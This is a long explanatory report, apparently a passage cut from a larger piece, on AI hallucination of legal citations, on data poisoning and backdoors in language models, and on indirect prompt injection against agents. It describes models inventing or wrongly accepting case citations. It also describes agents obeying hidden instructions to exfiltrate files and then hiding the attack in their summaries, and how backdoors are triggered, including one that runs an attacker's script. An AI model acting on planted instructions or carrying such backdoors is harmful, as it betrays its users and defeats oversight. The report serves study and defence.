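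The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin told Robert that he had logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Some of this decline is probably due to a delay in finding decisions. If the quarters go by date of decision, these figures imply that courts had issued about 1,630 such decisions by 17 May, but the database held only 1,455 on that day, so Charlotin must have found roughly 175 of them later. The latest figures will presumably rise too. Even if the count were level, there would be fewer errors per use, because more lawyers now use AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of American summer associates (law students working at firms) used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Nobody can calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many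 filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI, but Charlotin doesn't consider the number of cases large.

### Why language models invent sources

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed explanation, which has one part for each stage of training.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. Much of this text follows patterns, such as grammar or the layout of a legal citation, but some facts in it do not. No one can work out a person's birthday from their name, or the volume and page where a court decision is printed from the names of the litigants. A model can get such facts right only if it has memorised them.

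Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem by comparing writing with an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. Half the statements in this imaginary test are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. The model counts as accepting a statement if it assigns it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's own output that is false.
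- err_iiv is the share of statements that the model misjudges in the "is it valid?" test.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false responses available.
- δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies, for the statements it accepts. It is usually small after pretraining.

A question about a birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false dates, so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. If δ is negligible, a model that misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays will get at least 19% wrong when it generates such statements itself.

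For facts with no pattern, the theory also estimates a minimum error rate from the training data alone. This minimum is roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the data. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that when many items in a sample appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all.

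Legal citations fit this account well. Lawyers cite a famous precedent in thousands of documents, but an ordinary trial ruling may appear in the training data once or never, even though its citation follows the same format. One of the fake cases in *Mata* was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. A real Varghese had sued a Chinese pharmaceutical firm in 2008, and the fake citation is in the correct form, but no court decided the case. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that do not exist, likewise found that models behave much as they do with rare concepts.

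The theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable, because it covers models straight after pretraining, and developers then train them further. Kalai and colleagues note that a system would never hallucinate if it looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know". They argue that hallucination survives the further training because developers want high scores on standard tests. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right would score 0.1 points more on average.

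Their remedy is to change the scoring. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold printed in the question. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which does not fit its own formula.) An answer held at 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model does better to abstain. At 80% confidence the expected score is 0.2 and it should answer. For citations in a court filing a threshold of 0.99 might be more suitable, and a wrong answer would then cost 99 points.

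This proposal to change incentives is sensible, but the paper includes no experiment showing that a model trained under the new scoring hallucinates less. The proposal also requires the model's confidence to be accurate. A model that is 80% confident in answers that are right half the time will keep guessing and score badly. The change matters only if the tests on which companies compete adopt it, and on those tests a model that abstains more may look weaker to customers.

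### Tests of legal research tools and of current models

Legal publishers had meanwhile tried retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first searches a database of real documents, then gives the model the passages found and prompts it to answer based on them. Vendors advertised this as eliminating or avoiding hallucinations, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations.

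Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They registered their design in advance so that they could not adjust it to suit the results. They then put more than 200 questions to each tool, including some with a false premise. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 without retrieval.

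Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study had tested Practical Law, a product not designed for case-law research. The researchers answered that the company had refused them access to its Westlaw tool, which is designed for that work. When they later got access and tested it, it had the highest hallucination rate of the group. Thomson Reuters reported about 90% accuracy in its own tests. Both figures may be right, since the Stanford questions were deliberately difficult and the company's were presumably closer to ordinary use, but outsiders could inspect only the Stanford questions. LexisNexis's promise covered linked citations, and a link can lead to a real case that does not support the sentence citing it.

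These results are now two and a half years old, as are the rates of 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2 on questions about federal cases, which *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites from another 2024 study. The best current models do much better, at least on one measure. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions about Thai law and checked whether each statute section they cited exists. Without any search tool, Claude Fable 5.1 made 6,157 checkable citations and invented none. By the rule of thumb for tests without a failure, its true rate is below about 1 in 2,000, if the citations count as independent. Gemini 4 Argon invented one section in 3,692 citations, and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one in 4,940. Some small open-weight models did far worse, and the worst invented 53% of the sections it cited.

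It is unclear how far this applies to court cases. Statutes have a limited number of sections, which many documents quote, so on Kalai and colleagues' account they should be easier to get right than obscure rulings. But Thai law is presumably much rarer in training data than American law. A model can also cite a real section that is the wrong one for the question. With a search tool, the best model scored 7.78 out of 10 for its legal answers. Even when the researchers gave the models the exact sections the court had used, none scored much above 8.

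Demir tested what models do when the right source is missing. Each item gives an excerpt from an American court opinion in which a judge cites an earlier case, and the model has to pick out what that case decided (its holding) from five options. Every item also had a "none of these" option, which Demir made the right answer in 1,670 of the 5,314 items by replacing the correct holding with a similar one from another case. In those items, ordinary language models still chose a holding between 38% of the time (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 86% of the time (GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024). These were mostly small, cheap models on their lowest reasoning settings, so the strongest models might well abstain more often. The task is also harder than spotting a non-existent case, because all the holdings offered are real.

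The two studies are compatible. The best models now seldom invent a statute, but cheaper models, which many people use, often accept a source that doesn't fit.

### What each remedy leaves unfixed

Retrieval mostly prevents a model from citing sources that do not exist, because it gives the model real ones. But the search can miss the right source, and the model can misread it. In an earlier part of *NitiBench+*, a search of current Thai law found the sections the court had relied on only 40% of the time, and a search of the law as it stood when the court decided found them 48% of the time. When the court had applied a law that has since been repealed, answers based on the current text lost an average of 0.79 points out of 10. Kalai and colleagues write that a model trained on ordinary tests is still rewarded for guessing when the search finds nothing.

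Citation checking takes less work and is more certain. A program or a person looks up each citation in a database and compares both the name and the number, since the first fake case in *Ayinde* had a number that would have passed on its own. Databases can be wrong too. UNC Law Library recounts that when Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his order as a warning, Westlaw and Lexis both initially included its full text with working links. They corrected this within days. A bigger limitation is that a lookup shows only that a case exists. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that what matters is whether an authority supports the claim in that jurisdiction, at that date and at that stage of the proceedings. A dissenting opinion, for example, is a real document but not the law, so checking for support still requires reading the case.

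Calibrated refusal, in which a model abstains when its confidence is low, could catch some of these errors but makes the tool less useful. The most cautious system in Demir's test was Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each option instead of text. It still picked a holding in 30% of the items that had no correct option, and it abstained in 26% of the items that had one, compared with less than 8% for the ordinary language models. Combining the two kinds of model looks more promising. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model agreed, and sent the rest to a person, wrong citations fell by half. Whether that is worth the extra work depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary check, and Demir knows of no study that has measured this for legal research.

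Users cannot reliably stop an AI tool from answering when it is unsure by telling it not to. An English tax tribunal had advised people to give that instruction, but the High Court doubted that it materially reduces the risk of invented cases, and said the critical safeguard is to check the output against an authoritative source.

### How courts have responded

Courts have mostly used powers they already had. The High Court listed its powers, which range from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. It added that criticism alone would rarely be enough. Other courts have been more lenient. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* reports that the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit only reminded a lawyer to take care, although a dissenting judge counted "an astonishing number" of erroneous and hallucinated citations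 and wanted sanctions. In New York, an appeals court fined a lawyer $5,000 for filing 23 fake citations, many of them after he knew of the problem. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* notes that the court was not impressed by his argument that 90% of his citations were accurate.

In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 recent cases and found that the seriousness of the error sets the baseline penalty, but that candour, delay and concealment often determine how severe the penalty becomes. This gives lawyers a good reason to admit errors early but less reason to check their filings beforehand, since a prompt apology may reduce the penalty.

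Some judges have ordered lawyers to disclose their use of AI. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify that a filing contained no AI-generated text or that a person had checked it. But lawyers can only disclose AI use they know about. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a November 2026 Guardian report that a senior prosecutor had cited an invented case to the High Court, apparently from an AI answer to an internet search. Rules that require verification avoid this problem because they apply wherever the citation came from. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court required filings to include verification that the authorities in them exist and are accurately cited. The State Bar of California and Texas have proposed similar rules, according to Demir. These rules restate an existing duty, but a lawyer who has signed a verification will find it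 harder to plead ignorance.

Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes two further proposals. One would require people to attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite. That would stop some careless filers, but the lawyers in *Mata* produced copies that were also fake. The other would require courts to report AI-related sanctions to a central office, which would at least improve the statistics. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would hold machine-generated evidence to the reliability standard for expert witnesses when no expert presents it, but it would not affect citations in a brief.

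Guidance on invented cases has not been very effective. English regulators and professional bodies had been issuing warnings since 2023, but the High Court concluded in *Ayinde* that publishing guidance was not enough on its own. It told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures and warned that in future cases it would ask whether they had.

### Whether makers and sellers should share the duty

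When a lawyer is involved, there is a strong argument for leaving the duty to check citations with the lawyer. Looking up a case takes a few minutes and is free in England and for much of American law. If the maker of the tool were also liable for the filing, careless lawyers could blame someone else. The High Court compared AI research to the work of a trainee, for which the supervising lawyer is already responsible. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, takes the same view and recommends treating every AI document as a first-day clerk's draft.

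About 60% of the American cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. They have no professional training or licence to lose, and often cannot afford a lawyer. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* conjectures that they may also get worse answers, because they describe their problems in lay terms and a model may build on their mistaken assumptions. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure it. As Castel pointed out in *Mata*, invented cases also harm others, because the opposing party spends time and money exposing them and the court loses time it needs for other cases.

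Makers and sellers also control things that users cannot see. The range from zero to 53% in *NitiBench+* is a difference between products, and a litigant choosing a chatbot cannot easily learn where it falls. Marketing has made this worse. According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Charlotin has tracked vendors' claims and found that most overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly. Existing law can deal with some of this. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission made DoNotPay pay $193,000 over its claims to offer a "robot lawyer".

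Making developers liable for every false citation would probably go too far, because the easiest way for them to avoid the risk would be to block legal questions, which would most hurt people without a lawyer. Narrower duties seem better. Whoever signs a filing should be responsible for it, and whoever sells a legal tool should be held to what they advertise and should publish error rates from independent tests, including how often the tool reports that it has found nothing. General chatbots and search engines could also check each case they cite against a public database and mark those they can't find. This would not catch misreadings of real cases, but it would help the people least able to check citations themselves.

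Charlotin told Robert that most of this year's decline came from better models and tools. If he is right, developers have recently done more than judges to reduce the problem. This is evidence that developers can fix much of it, but it also weakens the case for a law forcing them to.

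## Poisoned training data: the 250-document experiment

Models tend to invent facts when their training data barely cover a topic. Attackers can also corrupt a model by planting material in its training data, which is called data poisoning. They often aim to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd string of characters. Tests without the trigger will not reveal the backdoor, so the developer may have no reason to suspect it.

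### How an outsider's text gets into a model

Developers pretrain language models mostly on text that automated crawlers copy from the public web. Many use Common Crawl, a public archive that releases a new collection of pages about once a month. They convert the pages to plain text, remove duplicates and discard what looks like junk. Anyone who can publish on the web can therefore add text that a future model may be trained on.

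Later training uses smaller datasets, which developers commission from contractors, buy, or download from sharing sites such as Hugging Face. Many companies also fine-tune another developer's model, which means training it further on examples of the task they need it for. They inherit whatever the model learned from the first developer's data.

Carlini and colleagues described two ways an attacker could poison training data in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Some datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired address from the list and change what later users download from it. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia just before someone takes a scheduled copy, leaving editors no time to undo the change.

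### The experiment

Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per weight, a ratio that makes efficient use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran each combination of model size, data amount and poison count three times, for a total of 72 models.

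Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The model was supposed to learn to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise. This behaviour is fairly harmless, and researchers can measure it without further training.

The measure was perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log pᵢ )

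Here n is the number of tokens in the output and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given the text before it. A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The team compared outputs for 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack. At every model size, the rise exceeded 200 with 250 poisoned documents, while the attack failed with 100.

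The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The last column below shows how many documents an attacker would need if the poisoned share had to stay at the level that worked on the smallest model.

| Weights | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed at a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
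| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

The training data grow almost 22-fold from the first row to the last, so the poisoned share shrinks by the same factor, yet 250 documents were enough each time. Under the older assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the data, the largest model would have required about 155,000 documents of this length. A plausible explanation is that the trigger occurs nowhere else, so the clean documents contain nothing to counteract what the model learns from the poisoned ones. Larger models also learn from fewer examples. If the pattern holds, larger training sets make the attack easier, because they offer more places to plant text while the number of documents needed stays about the same.

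The team found the same pattern in two other settings. In one, a backdoor made a model switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to that attack.

### How far the finding extends

The largest model in the study was small by current standards. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has about 31 times as many weights, and Meta trained it on roughly 60 times as many tokens. Anthropic acknowledged that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The team also put the documents directly into the training data, so no filter could remove them. They did not give the pretrained models the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Several studies from 2026 address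 these gaps.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on a web page would reach a training set. They detected comments on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. When they replaced real comments with poison in saved copies of pages, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed a widely used set of public filters. Multiplying the three rates gives a chance of about 0.13% that an attempt to poison a randomly chosen page would succeed. An attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 random pages to place 250 comments, or about 6,300 if they tried only pages with comments.

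Automated posting can reach either number, though these estimates probably overstate how easily an attacker could succeed. The researchers did not post on live websites, so they could not measure how many comments spam protection would stop. Their comments also averaged under 40 words, far shorter than the documents in the 250-document study, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments would work.

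Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a harmful behaviour would survive a full training process. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token collection, trained models of up to 4 billion weights on it, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The most effective poisoned documents stated as fact, in ordinary prose, that a certain trigger calls for a certain command, which downloads and runs the attacker's script. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path could occur naturally on a target's computers, so the attacker would not have to plant it. After the clean training, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, and the smallest, with 0.6 billion weights, did so on 13.1%.

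Later training does not reliably remove a backdoor. But a backdoor that works only 8% of the time on a single try would succeed at least once in 32 tries about 93% of the time. And 0.1% of this collection was about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the earlier study. With 2,500 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the success rate over 32 tries was 1.4%, in a single run. Nobody appears to have shown yet that a few hundred web documents can plant a seriously harmful behaviour that survives into a finished assistant.

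Whether a backdoor survives may depend on whether later training covers the same behaviour. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer, disabled a backdoor planted in the model's refusal training. Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same collection, but their backdoor survived, perhaps because examples of polite refusal teach a model little about file paths. Graf and colleagues instead planted a general bias, such as a preference for Boeing over Airbus. In their largest model, the bias raised the rate of favourable answers by 19 percentage points before fine-tuning but only 2.6 afterwards. Larger models lost more of the bias than smaller ones, the reverse of what Hu and colleagues found for their backdoor.

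Sometimes the share of poisoned documents matters rather than their number. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told one model to love a target such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, had it write short answers to everyday questions, and deleted every answer that visibly referred to the target. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. Using 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The share probably mattered because this poison had no trigger, so every clean example pulled the model's general attitude back towards normal.

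Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, each requested by a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned another copy of the model on these lists, and it never answered in German. After they mixed 100,000 clean lists requested by other users into the training data, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

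The paper explains this with a regression model, which in simplified form gives each feature of the input a weight:

tendency to use German = a · (number task) + b · (Michael)

Every poisoned example contains both features, so the poisoned data show only that a + b = 1, and training tends to attribute the German influence to the task. The clean examples contain the task without Michael or the German influence, so they push a towards 0 and leave b near 1. The experiment used small models and thousands of poisoned examples, so it does not show that the 250-document attack is any easier. But it does mean that a developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training on it alone may find nothing wrong.

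### Propaganda sites and tampered models

The best-known possible case of training-data poisoning outside experiments is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of articles, apparently more for crawlers than for human readers. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found that Common Crawl held 37 of the network's English-language pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

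DFRLab's evidence is weaker than its conclusion that training data had "already been compromised". It tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data end in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed. The model reproduced an article about biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word, but the article came from RT, a Russian state broadcaster. It reproduced nothing from another Russian propaganda site with nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. The model was also given the RT article's first sentence, so the test doesn't show that it would assert the article's claims when answering a question.

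The 40,000 pages are not comparable to the 250 documents, because Souly and colleagues used a trigger that appears nowhere else, whereas propaganda about Ukraine competes with much ordinary reporting on the same events. Propaganda's share of the text on a topic probably matters more than the number of pages, so obscure topics and less common languages would be the most exposed.

A chatbot can also repeat propaganda that was never in its training data, because many chatbots search the web before answering. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found chatbots citing Pravda pages as sources. A company can stop this within hours by blocking the sites, but it cannot easily take text back out of a trained model. (Prompt injection, which can also work through retrieved pages, is a separate attack.)

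NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated Pravda claims in 33% of answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticised NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own test of four chatbots, 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the citations came from narrow questions that reputable outlets had not covered, so they attributed the citations more to gaps in reliable information than to manipulation. The test used only 13 prompts, and an attacker could exploit such gaps on purpose. Still, the results fit retrieval better than poisoned training, and they suggest that most users would rarely see these claims.

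Model-sharing platforms have had clearer incidents, though most did not involve poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code hidden in a model's files, which runs when someone loads the model, from a backdoor in the weights. In 2024 the security firm JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that carried malicious code, which ordinary malware scanners can look for. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated tampering with weights by uploading a model that gave Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, under a misspelt version of a well-known developer's name. Mithril edited the weights directly and did not poison any data. There appears to be no publicly documented case of an attacker using planted web text to put a working backdoor into a widely used model.

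### Defences

Filtering takes fewer resources than other defences, and it does not have to be perfect. In the experiment, 100 poisoned documents were too few to work, so a filter that removed just over 60% of a 250-document attack would probably have stopped it. False alarms are also tolerable, since losing 0.1% of the clean text does almost no harm. However, an attacker can respond by posting more documents. If a filter catches 90% of them, the attacker needs 2,500 instead of 250, which is still not many.

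How much a filter catches depends on what the poison looks like. Graf and colleagues found that having a model rewrite web text, which some developers already do to improve quality, removed the signal from gibberish attacks but left about two-thirds of planted claims intact. A modern pipeline might therefore neutralize the documents in the 250-document study, but it would probably be less effective against the plain prose that Hu and colleagues used. Filters do even worse on poisoned fine-tuning data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones, and most of the filters it tried found none of the poisoned examples.

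Draganov and colleagues gave a filtering model a full description of their attack, but it caught less than 6% of the poisoned examples. Paraphrasing every example helped more than the paper suggests when it calls the reductions marginal. In one model, paraphrasing cut the rate of naming Ronald Reagan as a favourite from 78% to 24%. The effect was uneven, and the rate for the United Kingdom went up. Every example in these datasets was poisoned, which is more realistic for a file from a dishonest supplier than for a web crawl.

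Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to choose the documents first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, summarising the *International AI Safety Report*, describes the opposite imbalance, in which planting a few hundred documents takes little effort and defending against them takes far more. Anthropic is right that the attacker has to move first, but that helps little if the developer does not know what to look for.

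Provenance records show where each piece of data came from and who has changed it. A dataset's publisher can also attach a cryptographic hash, a short code that no longer matches the file if anyone alters it. The hash would defeat the attacker who buys an expired web address. It does nothing about text that was malicious when the publisher first collected it, because it only shows that the file hasn't changed since then. Graf and colleagues suggest using provenance to strip out comments or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, but they did not test this.

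Trigger search looks for a backdoor in the finished model. Models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so Microsoft's scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data, then tests which strings dominate the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable. Microsoft reports that the scanner worked on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, with few false alarms. It needs access to the weights, so customers cannot run it on a model they can use only through a company's service. It works best when the trigger produces one fixed response.

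*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples of the model's unprompted output was related to the backdoor. This was a harder case than the scanner was designed for, because a person can express an obsession in many ways, but a careful attacker could choose such a trigger for that reason.

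When a developer discovers poisoned data, the surest repair is to remove the documents and train again from scratch, but this is extremely expensive and works only if the developer can identify the documents. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened their German backdoor, so DFRLab overstates the case when it calls retraining from scratch the only fix. The backdoor weakened at different rates in different versions of the attack, so a developer could not know in advance how much clean training would be enough. For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check commands before they run. Requiring a person to approve any command that downloads and executes a script would block their attack whatever the trigger was.

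### What official guidance asks of developers

Governments have responded mainly with voluntary guidance. In November 2023, the British and American cyber security agencies and partners in other countries published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which names data poisoning as a threat and recommends that developers check their suppliers' security and document where training data came from. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies issued more detailed advice in *AI Data Security*, which recommends that organisations track provenance, verify datasets with hashes and digital signatures, screen data for anomalies, and seek assurances from suppliers of ready-made models about the data used to train them. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which is legally binding, also names data poisoning.

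The 2025 advice came out five months before the 250-document study. Its measures suit data that an organisation buys or downloads, where there is a supplier to question and a file to verify. They are much harder to apply to billions of web pages by unknown authors, and the study made poisoning by that route more worrying. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model cannot inspect the original training data unless the developer discloses them, so the supplier's assurance may be the only protection on the list available to it. That assurance is only as reliable as the supplier's checks, and the evidence on filters suggests that even a careful supplier could miss a well-disguised attack.

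## Hidden instructions that hijack AI agents

Prompt injection works on a finished AI system, unlike data poisoning, which works only if the attacker's text reaches a model during training. An attacker puts an instruction into an email, a web page or a file, and an AI system that later reads it may follow the instruction as if its user had given it. Anyone who can send an email can try this. The damage can be serious if the system is an agent that can also search its user's files and send messages.

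### One stream of text

Suppose Priya asks an email agent to summarise the latest message from her accountant. Somebody has hidden an instruction in the email, in white text on a white background, to end any summary with a soup recipe. The agent's software converts the whole email to plain text, including the hidden instruction, and joins it to the developer's standing instructions and Priya's request. The model receives all this as one sequence of tokens and predicts what should come next. It has learned from its training that an instruction is usually followed by text that carries it out, so Priya's summary may end with a soup recipe.

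Most systems insert markers to show which text came from the developer, which from the user and which from outside. But these markers are tokens like the rest of the text. Nothing in the software enforces the boundaries they indicate, and the model has only learned from examples how much weight to give them.

A soup recipe does no harm, but an agent also acts by producing text. When the model writes a correctly formatted request to send a message, the software sends the message. If the hidden line had asked the agent to send Priya's bank statements to an outside address, the agent might have done so and then written a good summary of the tax deadline, leaving Priya no reason to look further.

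Security researchers call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection because the attacker never uses the system directly. It differs from a jailbreak, in which the user tries to get harmful help, because the user is usually the victim.

Databases used to have a similar problem. In an SQL injection (SQL is the language of most databases), someone types a database command into a website's form, and a carelessly written site passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and leave a slot for the visitor's text. The database never executes what is in the slot. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models have no equivalent of the slot, because they only predict the next token,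 and concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. This judgement applies to current language models, and a different kind of model might not have the same weakness.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports detailed measurements of the problem from a competition. The security company Gray Swan AI ran the competition with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

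The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools for tasks such as shopping or managing a home, in 15 it worked on software, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Each scenario specified the user's ordinary request, the one place where the attacker could write, and the harmful action the attacker had to cause. In one, the user asked about urgent emails, and the attacker had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

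In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the exact harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final answer to the user from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including whether the answer gave no sign of the attack. Each score had to exceed 7. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the language model. The attack success rates count every attempt, including those that participants abandoned without asking for a verdict.

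Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3% of the total, and at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the 37 scenarios left after the organisers excluded four trial scenarios from the final figures, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in every scenario and Opus 4.5 in 13. Successes against each model accumulated at a roughly steady pace, so participants did not seem to be running out of ideas.

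More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its attack success rate was weak (−0.31) and could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had about the same science score, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to how each company trains its models. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI co-wrote the paper, and those companies' models did well. But participants saw only random names for the models, and a program made most of the judgements about harmful actions, so favouring a company would have been hard.

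The headline rates understate how often agents obeyed the attacker, because they usually count only attacks that also stayed hidden. Attacks that are discovered can still do harm, since an attacker who has stolen a file may not care whether its owner finds out later. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and around half of those stayed hidden. For Opus 4.5, 24% of the harmful actions stayed hidden, which, combined with its headline rate, implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts.

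In other respects, the competition was easier for attackers than real life. Participants could read the whole conversation in advance and knew which action they needed, while an outsider writing to Priya would have to guess what her agent can do. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to a single attempt. That is probably right for an average participant, but the average includes many unskilled attempts. One participant found a template that, with minimal changes, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

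### Low rates and repeated attempts

A rate of 0.5% sounds low, but attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 39%. At 8.5% per attempt, ten attempts give a 59% chance. Sending an email costs almost nothing, and an attacker can send the same message to thousands of people.

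But real attempts are not independent. A text that fails against a model will often fail again, so sending it 100 times gives a lower chance of success than the formula suggests. A text that has worked once is much more likely to work again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half succeeded again. An attacker can therefore practise on their own account, discard the failures and send only the text that worked. If the victim's agent is set up in a similar way, the first message might have an even chance of success. The effort of finding such a text protects users of a strong model. It took about 200 attempts on average for Opus 4.5, and for most of the harmful actions nobody found a text that worked.

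Attacks that succeed against a strong model often work on other models too. The researchers took 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5.

### Newer models and attacks outside the laboratory

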